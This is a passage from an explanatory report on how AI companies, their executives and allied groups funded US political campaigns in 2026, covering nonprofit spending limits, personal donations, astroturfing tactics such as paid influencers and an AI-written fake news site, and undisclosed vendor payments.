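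Crossroads shows how a group can operate near the limit. In 2010 it spent about $39.1 million, according to the FEC, of which about $16.5 million (42%) went to independent expenditures and electioneering communications. Most of the rest paid for other communications and grants to other groups. Under the 50% reading, Crossroads could not have spent nearly as much on campaigns and kept its tax status without this non-election spending.

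The ceiling effect does not occur if the group stays well below its limit or saves the restricted money for a later year. It would also disappear if courts ruled that a 501(c)(4) may not campaign at all. The higher ceiling is most useful to donors who want to stay anonymous, since others can give directly to a super PAC.

Substitution supplies the money for more election spending, and the higher ceiling determines how much of that money the group may spend on elections, so the two effects should not be added together.

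### What Public First Action's figures suggest

By September 30, 2026, Public First Action had sent about $24.3 million to its three super PACs. The table combines the totals on Transformer's campaign-finance tracker.

| Super PAC | Received from Public First Action | Total raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $15.4 million | $20.7 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $7.9 million | $8.4 million |
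| Public First PAC | $1.0 million | $4.9 million |

The total the nonprofit sent to the super PACs is too small to prove that Anthropic's money went to elections as Crossroads' did. In June, the network announced that it had raised more than $80 million. Individuals had given about $4 million of that directly to the super PACs, and another $20 million was Anthropic's first gift. That leaves roughly $56 million from other donors to the nonprofit, more than twice what it had sent the super PACs by the end of September. If the network's fundraising claim is true, the nonprofit had enough money from other donors to cover the transfers.

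If the nonprofit had spent only that $56 million, a 50% limit would have allowed $28 million for elections, enough for the transfers, but a 40% limit would have allowed only about $22 million, which was too little. Including all of Anthropic's $40 million raises the 40% limit to about $38 million, enough for the transfers. So the gifts may have made no difference to what the group could legally spend on elections, or they may have kept the transfers within a lower limit set by cautious lawyers. This is a rough estimate because it uses money raised instead of money spent in a year, and it omits any campaigning the nonprofit paid for directly, such as the Blackburn advertisements.

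Substitution is harder to test because it depends on what the group would have done without Anthropic. Either substitution or the election calendar could explain the timing of the group's transfers. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists only one transfer before Anthropic's announcement, of $50,000 in December 2025. The group then sent $5.5 million between February 17 and February 24, starting five days after the announcement. Perhaps the gift reassured the group that it could afford both education and campaigns. But the Texas and North Carolina primaries were in early March, so a new network that wanted to affect them had to move money in February anyway.

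The second gift may similarly have freed Public First Action's other donations for other uses. The group launched its $15 million project for conservatives four days before Anthropic announced the gift, as Baeza Garcia reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026). Anthropic's money could pay for most of such a project. The gift freed as much as $15 million if the group had already planned to pay for the project from other donations, but little or nothing if the group launched it because it knew Anthropic's money was coming. The group's budget from before the gift would show which, but the group has not published one.

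### What the restriction does achieve

The restriction prevents a direct transfer, so Public First Action had to find other donors for all its election spending. Without the restriction, the group could have sent all $20 million of the first gift to its super PACs, within the limits of tax law, and Anthropic would have risked violating the contractor ban.

This seems to have limited the network at first. Transformer found that the super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending by mid-April, and suggested that the network might be a "paper tiger". According to Axios, the super PACs had about $2.8 million among them at the end of March, while Public First Action said it had more than $50 million and Leading the Future reported roughly $51 million.

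But Anthropic's gift could account for at most $20 million of the nonprofit's $50 million, so the restriction alone does not explain why so little had reached the super PACs. The group may have been staying below its ceiling, or it may have preferred to send money only when a race needed it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that the super PACs again had little cash at the end of June, about $1.8 million in total. By then they had spent millions on Bores, so the low balance may reflect recent spending rather than a lack of funding.

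The shortage ended in June, when Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days, by its own account. Axios reported that none of this came from Anthropic. By December 1 the super PACs had spent about $26.4 million on candidates, including $15 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent on Bores. The restriction kept Anthropic's money out of that race, but the network could still spend other donors' money on it.

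### The value of looking like a campaign donor

A gift can affect elections even if nobody spends it on them. Leading the Future follows a model that Sledge describes as building a huge fund and using it to punish opponents and reward allies. Much of such a fund's power comes from what politicians expect it to do. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill will worry less about attacks if a rich company seems ready to pay for a defense.

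For two months Anthropic seemed ready to give more. Transformer argued that the company's extraordinary growth led people to assume many more millions could follow, which let the network appear strong without spending the money. Anthropic and Public First Action could have corrected the news reports at any time. Their silence doesn't show that they meant to mislead anyone, but Public First Action had an obvious reason not to correct the mistake.

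Transformer's argument is plausible, but the article named no donor or politician who acted on the false impression, and later fundraising counts somewhat against it. The group's largest known surge of donations came in June, two months after Transformer reported the restriction. Donors who had followed the news gave even though they knew Anthropic's money could not pay for campaigns. The organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the other side's spending.

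Others may never have noticed the correction. In September, Campaign Legal Center still counted Anthropic among the donors engaged in an "open effort to elect candidates". Citation Needed still describes the super PAC network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. That description is wrong about whose dollars paid for the campaigns unless the group broke the restriction, though it may be close to the truth in economic terms if substitution was large. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) was more careful about the second gift, reporting both the restriction and the names of candidates the allied committees had supported.

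### The other donors

Anthropic is the only publicly known donor to Public First Action. The group has a policy of not naming the others. When Transformer asked in April how much of its money the group could use for elections, a spokesperson did not answer.

The super PACs name their direct donors, but most of their money comes from the nonprofit. Based on the figures on Transformer's tracker, the nonprofit supplied about three quarters of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money and 94% of Defending Our Values PAC's. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, Transformer calculated in April that at least $5.5 million of the super PACs' money had come from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic. The same calculation now gives $24.3 million.

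Leading the Future names the donors behind its election money, but not all of the donors behind Build American AI. The public knows who gave Public First Action $40 million that cannot be used for elections, but not who gave most of the money that went to elections.

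## When executives and employees give, does the company give?

OpenAI gives nothing to political groups, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future. Anthropic's $40 million can't be spent on campaigns, but its chief executive and five of his colleagues gave $3.15 million to a super PAC that can spend on them. US law treats these gifts as the donors' own, but politicians, reporters and the companies' employees often treat them as the companies'.

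### Whose money it is in law

People who work for a company may spend their own money in ways the company may not. In the 2026 elections, a person could give a federal candidate $3,500 each for the primary and general elections, and any amount to a super PAC. FEC rules also let officers and employees of a federal contractor contribute from their personal assets. Brockman could therefore give to a super PAC even if OpenAI's defense work prevents the company from doing so.

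The main safeguard is a ban on contributing in someone else's name. A company would break this ban by paying an employee a bonus to cover a donation. But the donor's whole fortune may still come from the company, and the donor may discuss the gift with colleagues there.

Super PACs must ask larger donors for their employer's name, which lets trackers sort gifts by company but also leads to mistakes. The Washington Examiner wrote that Public First PAC had received $5,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI says it has never given to a super PAC, so the money almost certainly came from an employee.

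An investment firm's money is harder to separate from its partners'. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers the super PAC's first months, lists $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, part of Andreessen Horowitz. It also attributes half of that sum each to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, because election rules treat a partnership's gift as coming from both the firm and its partners. The filing lists no contribution from OpenAI. It lists $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, and mentions OpenAI only as Greg Brockman's employer.

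### OpenAI and the founding of Leading the Future

Leading the Future grew out of conversations in 2025. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that Brockman, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz took part in early talks about the need for industry-friendly policies. Andreessen and Horowitz pledged $50 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, and the network said the Brockmans would give another $50 million. The super PAC received the first $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $100,000 from Perplexity on August 22, then $25 million from the Brockmans on September 12. Nobody else contributed to it that year.

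Lehane joined the early talks, and Transformer reports that he was one of several people who advised on creating the super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also think he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders. OpenAI and Leading the Future neither confirmed nor denied this when Transformer asked. According to Nathan Calvin of the AI-policy group Encode, quoted in Obsolete, Vlasto had been the main spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Lehane helped to build. Lehane told Wired that he had given Leading the Future no feedback since its launch, and that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

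The $25 million is still not OpenAI's money, but the venture is hard to describe as purely private because political strategy is a large part of Lehane's job at OpenAI.

### The statement of June 1

At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, one employee told Transformer. On May 28, Build American AI criticized a requirement for outside audits in an Illinois AI bill. The same day, Gizmodo reports, Brockman responded to claims that OpenAI was funding the network by saying that the money came from him and his wife.

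OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) four days later. The company said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and had no employee-funded PAC. It also said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," and promised to be transparent if its approach changed.

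According to Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, the statement was partly for OpenAI's own staff, and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave them a preview. Some employees were pleased. One researcher, Shantanu Jain, said employees could now show the post to congressional staff, which suggests he expected those staff to need convincing.

The public evidence doesn't fully support the Tech Oversight Project's accusation that OpenAI told "outright lies" about its role in creating the group. The statement's claims may all have been true in June 2026, but it did not mention that OpenAI's head of global affairs had helped set up the network a year earlier. An employee judging how separate the two were would have wanted to know that.

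A month before the statement, Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, had described the relationship differently, telling Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who did what, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

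Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Leamer was describing a network that Moffatt and Vlasto ran, and he may not have known whose account the money came from. The filing for 2025 by the super PAC, Leading the Future, shows no gift from OpenAI, which supports the denials. Outsiders cannot check the denials for Build American AI, because the nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors. The Brockmans' money may also have reached Build American AI indirectly. Leading the Future gave it $500,000 in October 2025, when the couple had supplied about half of the super PAC's funds.

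### OpenAI's staff and the missing $25 million

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that, and another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Alex Bores. He told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

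These gifts were less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. They mattered more to Guardrails Alliance, which had raised only about $742,000 by the end of June. Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, told Fearn that OpenAI's staff evidently felt free to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

The Brockmans' other $25 million had not come. Leading the Future had told the New York Times in February that it would arrive by the end of March. Ten days after the June 1 statement, Brockman told staff in a message that he had no plans to give it, which became public only when the Times reported it on September 30, according to Stan.

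Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and the title of Lovely's article credits employees. Brockman's complaint about the distraction supports these accounts. But the money was already late before the May meeting, and Brockman also disagreed with some of the group's spending, so staff pressure was probably one of several reasons.

### What Anthropic's people gave

Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC in May 2026. The largest earlier gift of his that the Washington Examiner mentions was $5,000 to a committee supporting Joe Biden in 2020, when he worked at OpenAI. Five colleagues also gave to Public First PAC. News reports put their total at "more than $2 million" or $2.2 million, and the filings collected on Transformer's *Anthropic* page show $2,154,900. Their gifts ranged from $5,000 to $999,900.

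The table compares the main personal gifts from people at the two companies. The Anthropic figures come from Transformer's page as of mid-October. The OpenAI figures come from Leading the Future's filing, Fearn, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local's August analysis of federal filings.

| Donors | Recipients | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
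| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC | $25 million |
| Cerón Uribe, OpenAI | Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC | $400,000 |
| Other OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | More than $15,000 |
| OpenAI employees | The Bores and Scott Wiener campaigns | $179,000 |
| Dario Amodei | Public First PAC | $1 million |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First PAC | $2,154,900 |
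| Two of those five | Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC | $205,000 |
| Daniel Ziegler, Anthropic | Dream NYC | $790,000 |
| Anthropic employees | Seven congressional campaigns | $780,162 |
| Anthropic employees | AnthroPAC | $360,074 |

Ziegler and Cerón Uribe, employees of rival companies, together gave Dream NYC $990,000, equal to about 40% of the $2.48 million it spent supporting Bores. Their colleagues also gave directly to Bores and to Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress, whose AI safety bill OpenAI's leaders had opposed. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* argues that direct donations can help a campaign in ways that super PAC money cannot, because the candidate decides how to spend them and broadcasters must sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates shortly before an election.

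AnthroPAC, the company's corporate PAC, gives employees' money in the company's name, whereas Amodei gave his own money in his own name. The PAC has a bipartisan board, and Anthropic's treasurer signed its founding document, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*. Many employees had made five gifts averaging $416. One such gift a month would total $4,992 a year, just under the $5,000 cap, so they were probably giving through payroll deductions. The $360,074 would cover the maximum contributions to 36 candidates. It is reasonable to treat the PAC's contributions as Anthropic's political choices, even though the company supplied none of the money.

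### Did personal gifts replace the money Anthropic withheld?

Amodei and his colleagues gave about $3.36 million to Public First Action's three super PACs. That is about a twelfth of the company's $40 million and about a seventh of what the nonprofit had sent the super PACs by the end of September.

But the employees' money was more useful than its size suggests, because the super PACs were short of cash that spring and Bores's primary was in June. Public First PAC raised $3.4 million between April and June, over 90% of it from Amodei and his colleagues. A chart in Mission Local's article shows about $4 million going from Public First PAC to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent most of its money on Bores. By the end of September, Public First PAC had raised only about $1.75 million from everyone else, so the transfer must have included about $2 million from people at Anthropic.

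Anthropic employees may have given more than this, because they could also have donated to Public First Action, which would not have to name them. The restriction on Anthropic's donations would not cover those gifts. Brad Carson denies that the network is an Anthropic tool. He told Fortune (2026) that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. If so, the network would have existed without Anthropic, though perhaps with less to spend in June.

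There is no public evidence that Anthropic asked anyone to make up for the restriction. Amodei gave in May, about a month after the company disclosed the restriction. He may have seen a gap that only personal money could fill, or he may have wanted Bores to win. His motive would not change how the network could spend the gift, but the gift would be part of a corporate plan only if the company had requested it.

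### Should an executive's gift count as the company's?

The source of a donor's money doesn't show that the company gave, though it is the simplest reason to attribute the gift to the company. Brockman and Amodei can give millions because their companies have become so valuable. But Cerón Uribe's pay also came from OpenAI, so by this standard the company was funding both Leading the Future and the super PAC that opposed it.

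A better reason is that the executive and the company want the same thing from government. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) points out that federal safety requirements could reduce profits by delaying new models, and both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. A president who owns part of the company would lose some of that profit. This reason applies only to gifts related to the company's business. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has given at least $276 million to help Republicans since July. Counting that money as xAI's spending on AI policy would make every other developer's spending look trivial and reveal little about what xAI wants from AI law.

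Shared interest connects Amodei's gift to his company more closely than Brockman's. Anthropic and its chief executive paid different parts of one network to promote similar policies. OpenAI and Leading the Future have sometimes disagreed, for example over state AI laws. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that the super PAC and the company's global affairs team had "entirely opposite views on certain issues". (The network has since moved closer to OpenAI's position on some of those laws.)

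Some evidence does link Brockman's political donations to OpenAI. The company's head of global affairs helped create the group that received Brockman's money and gave him general advice about political spending. No comparable report exists about Amodei's gift. Brockman also told Wired in February that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission. The remark does not prove that he was acting for OpenAI, since people often join a company because they believe in its mission, but it weakens the claim that the gifts had nothing to do with the company.

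Theodore Schleifer, who covers political donors for the New York Times, thinks the ambiguity is the purpose of giving in a personal capacity, because "you can have it both ways". A company can disown the gift when it is embarrassing and take credit for it when that helps. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with Jain's wish to show OpenAI's post to congressional staff. If Kasten is right, the donation influenced how legislators understood OpenAI's position, whether or not the company meant it to.

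The best argument against attributing these donations to the company is that executives and employees are also citizens. If the public treated every employee's donation as the company's, employers would have a reason to discourage donations they disliked. California, where both companies have their headquarters, forbids employers from making rules that stop employees from taking part in politics, and it would be unfair to hold a company responsible for speech it cannot legally prevent.

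Dissent inside a company strengthens this argument as it applies to ordinary employees. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that OpenAI's staff were not "blindly following" their employers. Their skills are also hard to replace, which makes it safer for them to disagree in public. Anthropic's employees mostly gave on the same side as Amodei, but that may only be because people who favor AI regulation choose to work there. Even at Anthropic, not everyone agrees, since Shultz reports that co-founder Tom Brown has begun giving to Republican causes.

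A president or chief executive has a weaker case for describing a donation as dissent from the company. A researcher who gives $5,000 to a candidate cannot decide what the company will ask of Congress, but Brockman and Amodei can influence that decision. A legislator may therefore reasonably treat their donations as a sign of what their companies will want.

A combined total like Campaign Legal Center's is a sensible way to measure how much people with a stake in AI are spending on politics, but it doesn't show what any one company spent. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI itself gave nothing to Leading the Future. But Brockman's $25 million is evidence about OpenAI's political influence, because he is its president, the money went to a group concerned with its regulation, and a senior colleague helped set up that group. Amodei's gift is also evidence about his company's political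 influence, because the company was already funding the same network's other work.

### What boards can do

Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability told Fearn that "contributions by top executives can pose a serious risk to a company". He advises boards to consider the reputational damage when an executive's personal political activity overlaps with the company's business or regulatory interests, as both Brockman's and Amodei's gifts do. Fearn adds that it is especially hard to keep an executive's giving separate from the company's when the donor is still its president rather than a retired founder or passive investor.

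Freed asks boards to consider the risk of these gifts, but he doesn't ask boards to forbid them. A board could ask senior executives to tell it about large political donations in advance and keep the company's political staff from advising on them. OpenAI would have had an easier time in 2026 if Lehane had stayed out of Leading the Future from the start. A board could also publish its policy on executives' donations. OpenAI's promise of transparency covers only the company's own giving, so it did not oblige anyone to announce that Brockman had dropped the other $25 million.

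## What happens when the public cannot see who is paying?

People argued about Brockman's and Amodei's gifts because they could see who had made them. Other AI campaigns in 2026 reached voters, legislators and charities without telling them where the money came from.

A claim that fifty different state laws would ruin a small startup is equally true or false whether Meta or a law professor makes it, but people rarely check such claims for themselves. A legislator's aide with twenty AI bills to read will look at who supports each one. If a dozen child-safety groups have endorsed a bill, the aide may assume that a dozen organizations with no commercial interest have examined it. If one AI company recruited them all, the endorsements are much weaker evidence that the bill protects children.

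AI companies and their investors also have a reason to keep their political funding hidden. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew the candidate had an AI super PAC's backing. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll to help its own side, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Still, the poll would make a consultant hesitate to name an AI company in an advertisement.

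Astroturfing means presenting a paid campaign as spontaneous public support. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because genuine public support is called "grassroots". A campaign can do this by hiding who pays for it, how many people support it or who wrote its messages. Spending money to find supporters is not astroturfing in itself. Unions and environmental groups buy advertisements and give their members sample letters to send, and the members usually mean what they sign.

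### Half a million names

Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, says more than 500,000 people have signed up as its "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports, based on Google's and Meta's public data, that the group's sign-up ads had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 and drawn 10 to 12 million views by the beginning of March 2026.

That works out to $1.00 to $1.20 per name for 500,000 names, or one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views. This sign-up rate is high for online advertising, so some of the names may have come from elsewhere, though Transformer thinks the advertisements produced most of them. Leading the Future's leaders later said the list had close to a million names. If the group had stopped advertising in March, the cost per name would be as low as 50 cents, but it probably kept advertising.

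A name on the list shows that someone saw an advertisement about helping American AI companies "beat China", or keeping jobs "here at home", and typed in their contact details. It is little evidence of what kind of AI law that person wants. Some of the advertisements openly opposed "state-by-state AI rules", but others said that "Congress must act now", which sounds like a call for regulation. Build American AI's website then offered supporters a letter asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Most Americans tell pollsters that the government does too little about AI, so some of the people who signed up may want stricter rules than the group does.

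Many of the people who joined through advertisements are no doubt real supporters. Better evidence of their commitment would be how many later wrote to a legislator in their own words, came to a meeting or gave money. Build American AI did not answer Transformer's questions about the campaign. Brad Carson of Public First Action, its main rival, called the list "vaporware", a term for software that a company announces but never delivers. The list may be more useful than that suggests. If one person in fifty calls Congress when asked by email, it will produce 10,000 calls.

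### The crypto precedent

Transformer argues that the list follows a model from the cryptocurrency industry. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, was a main donor to the super PAC Fairshake. It also created a 501(c)(4) called the Stand With Crypto Alliance, which was formally separate from the super PAC but often worked toward the same goals. The alliance graded candidates on their crypto positions and set up local chapters whose members wrote to and called their representatives. It also took supporters to the Capitol at least four times to ask for policies that Coinbase wanted. Many people credit OpenAI's Chris Lehane with designing this strategy.

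Few of the alliance's members became effective organizers, but their existence was enough to let the industry talk about what the "crypto voter" wanted instead of what a few executives wanted. A politician who dismissed the industry's demands risked seeming to dismiss constituents. Reporters who found little sign of a crypto voting bloc had to cite Stand With Crypto's numbers as evidence to the contrary.

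Leading the Future promised similar work when it launched, but an AI group has a harder task. People who own cryptocurrency may lose money if Congress regulates it badly. Most chatbot users have no comparable stake in light rules for the company that makes the chatbot, and many worry about their jobs. A list of ordinary supporters is therefore more valuable to the AI industry and harder to build without advertising.

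### Influencers, anonymous accounts and a fake reporter

In the spring of 2026, marketing agencies offered influencers money to spread Build American AI's message about China. They approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers the influencer business, and she wrote about the offer in Wired. According to Obsolete, the deals included $5,000 for a single TikTok video. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, told Lorenz the goal was to subtly shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans.

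Many people sincerely hold that view, and Anthropic promotes a version of it too. But viewers follow an influencer partly because they trust that person's judgment, and here an advocacy group was paying for the opinion. If a label disclosed that Build American AI had paid, viewers could take the payment into account, but they still would not know who funds Build American AI.

The group's anonymous accounts were more deceptive. Lorenz and the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies, linked Build American AI to accounts on X that appeared to belong to unconnected people. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. Another, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of them. It posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People associated with Leading the Future had blamed that kind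 of language for such attacks. Transformer reports that Build American AI then admitted that one of its vendors was responsible for multiple accounts the investigation had exposed.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a hostile account, adds that almost everyone who shared this material was affiliated with the network. It names an OpenAI executive and Josh Vlasto, one of the network's leaders. Sharing a post does not prove that they knew who wrote it.

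An account like "John Doomer" invents an opponent for its sponsor and makes the real ones look dangerous, which goes further than exaggerating the sponsor's support. Someone who disagreed with AI safety advocates could have criticized them openly, but the account's violent posts would have been useless if published under an industry group's name.

The Midas Project had already found another vendor's work. Tyler Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes an email that Nathan Calvin of Encode received from a "Michael Chen", who wanted written answers for a story about a Tennessee AI bill. Chen said he worked for The Wire by Acutus, a news site with no named editors or reporters. Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through an AI detector, which classified 69% as entirely machine-written and three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code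 was better evidence, as it included a button to generate a story draft and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. People typically spent less than a minute on the final review. At least one expert, a Harvard Business School professor, had given the site comments believing that independent journalists ran it.

Johnston's evidence about who paid is weaker. He connected the site to a New Hampshire public-relations firm whose client list includes Targeted Victory, the consulting firm of Zac Moffatt, who co-leads Leading the Future. About 15% of the articles were about AI, and they tended to repeat the network's arguments. The rest promoted varied interests, including drug companies and Republican Senate candidates, so the site probably had several paying customers. Leading the Future confirmed part of the connection, saying that a third-party vendor had used the platform without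 its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract. Johnston's report does not show that OpenAI knew about the site, although he calls the network "OpenAI's super PAC".

The network blamed a vendor for both the anonymous accounts and the fake reporter. That may be true, since campaigns often hire firms that hire other firms. But a client chooses its vendors and can ask what they do. The influencer agency told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto, so the network's leaders seem to have supervised at least that campaign closely.

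### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI's dispute with child-safety groups in California began with a bill on children's use of AI. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then each proposed a ballot measure.

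On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would have required AI companies to estimate users' ages, give parents more control and stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children and required independent safety audits every year. The state attorney general would have enforced the rules. OpenAI pledged $10 million to support the measure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

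Other advocates opposed the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition letter in March asking OpenAI to withdraw it. EPIC argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that companies should not write the rules for harms they cause. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations that they linked to ChatGPT. If EPIC was right about the limits on lawsuits, OpenAI had a large financial interest in the measure, and a child-safety group would want to know about that interest before publicly supporting it.

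Many of the groups the campaign approached did not know that OpenAI was funding it. According to Mysterium VPN's summary of the San Francisco Standard's investigation, February emails to child-safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and left out OpenAI, as did the coalition's homepage and membership page. The Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, and Futurism says lawyers working for the company founded it.

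By then the partners had put the ballot measure on hold. Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* says that Common Sense Media met with opponents in February and that the sponsors turned to the state legislature instead. In March the coalition asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial". At least two groups left after they learned who was paying. One nonprofit leader told the Standard it was "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but stopped short of calling them lies. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo.

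The groups probably agreed with most of what they had endorsed, so their complaint was mainly about whom they had helped. OpenAI could answer that it had never kept its involvement secret. It had announced the partnership jointly with Common Sense Media, and its *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with California in January, names the committee "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety". That filing was public, but a small charity deciding whether to sign a list of priorities does not usually search campaign filings first. If the law requires a committee to put its sponsor in its official name, the emails could have used that name too.

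OpenAI's June 1 statement said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. The coalition was not a super PAC and backed no candidate. Whether OpenAI had funded a campaign depends on what the word covers. California treats an effort to pass a ballot measure as an election campaign, and by that definition OpenAI had sponsored one. But OpenAI was answering questions about Leading the Future, which supports and attacks candidates, so it probably meant candidates' campaigns. On that reading the statement is accurate, though someone who read only the statement might wrongly conclude that OpenAI stays out of every kind of election. (OpenAI may also have spent much less than the $10 million it pledged, since the measure was on hold within weeks.)

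The same statement also said that AI advocacy groups should avoid "tactics like astroturfing" that hide from officials and voters what they are really choosing between. That is harder to reconcile with the coalition's emails. OpenAI had also said in February that it does not give to outside groups because it wants to control its political spending. Through the coalition, it had that control but did not speak openly in its own name. OpenAI has since returned to doing so, for example in a letter to Newsom about a later bill, SB 1119, in which it described ChatGPT's protections for teenagers and cited its agreement with Common Sense Media.

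### $38.7 million through two Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who pays them. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that Leading the Future's two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, were hiding the firms that worked for them (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*). Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reports that Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending, more than $6.4 million, to a new company called Lantern Production Consultants, and that American Mission had paid 94.4%, more than $4.1 million, to another called Summit Ridge Media Group. The two companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertising. Both were registered in Delaware and gave mail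 centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

The practice continued after the complaint. By late October, Think Big had spent $21.3 million through Lantern and American Mission had spent $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an analysis by Sledge. The total of $38.7 million is more than three and a half times the sum in the complaint.

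A super PAC may hire one firm to run its advertising, and that firm may use subcontractors. Campaign Legal Center argues that the super PAC has to name the subcontractors if the firm exists only to conceal them. The dispute is therefore about whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are real businesses dealing with the super PACs at arm's length. The shared start date and the mail centers suggest they are not, but outsiders have not seen the contracts. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The FEC lacked the quorum to decide.

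Campaign Legal Center suggests that the real vendors may not want people to know that they work against AI regulation or for both parties. This is a plausible guess. The tactic is not unique to AI, since Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against a super PAC called Lead Left and a Texas congressional candidate.

This is also not astroturfing, because voters can find out who supplied the money. Koltai traced $20 million to each affiliate from Leading the Future, whose own donors are public. The missing names matter more to watchdogs. Without them, outsiders cannot rule out that a firm working for both a super PAC and the candidate it supports is helping them coordinate illegally, or that a super PAC's managers are paying themselves through a company nobody recognizes.

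### "Big Tech" and Public First Action

Public First Action describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", though its only disclosed donor in early 2026 was Anthropic, which Transformer noted was worth $380 billion. The phrase usually refers to older companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta, and the group does oppose Meta and others over preemption. But Google and Amazon are among Anthropic's investors, and a viewer who hears "Big Tech" is unlikely to guess that one of the most valuable AI companies is paying for part of the campaign.

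This is much milder than inventing a person, because Anthropic announced its gifts itself and Public First Action's leaders use their own names. The larger gap in disclosure is the money from donors whom the group will not identify. Transformer called this ironic in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, since one of the group's main aims is to make AI companies more transparent.

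### The case for donor privacy

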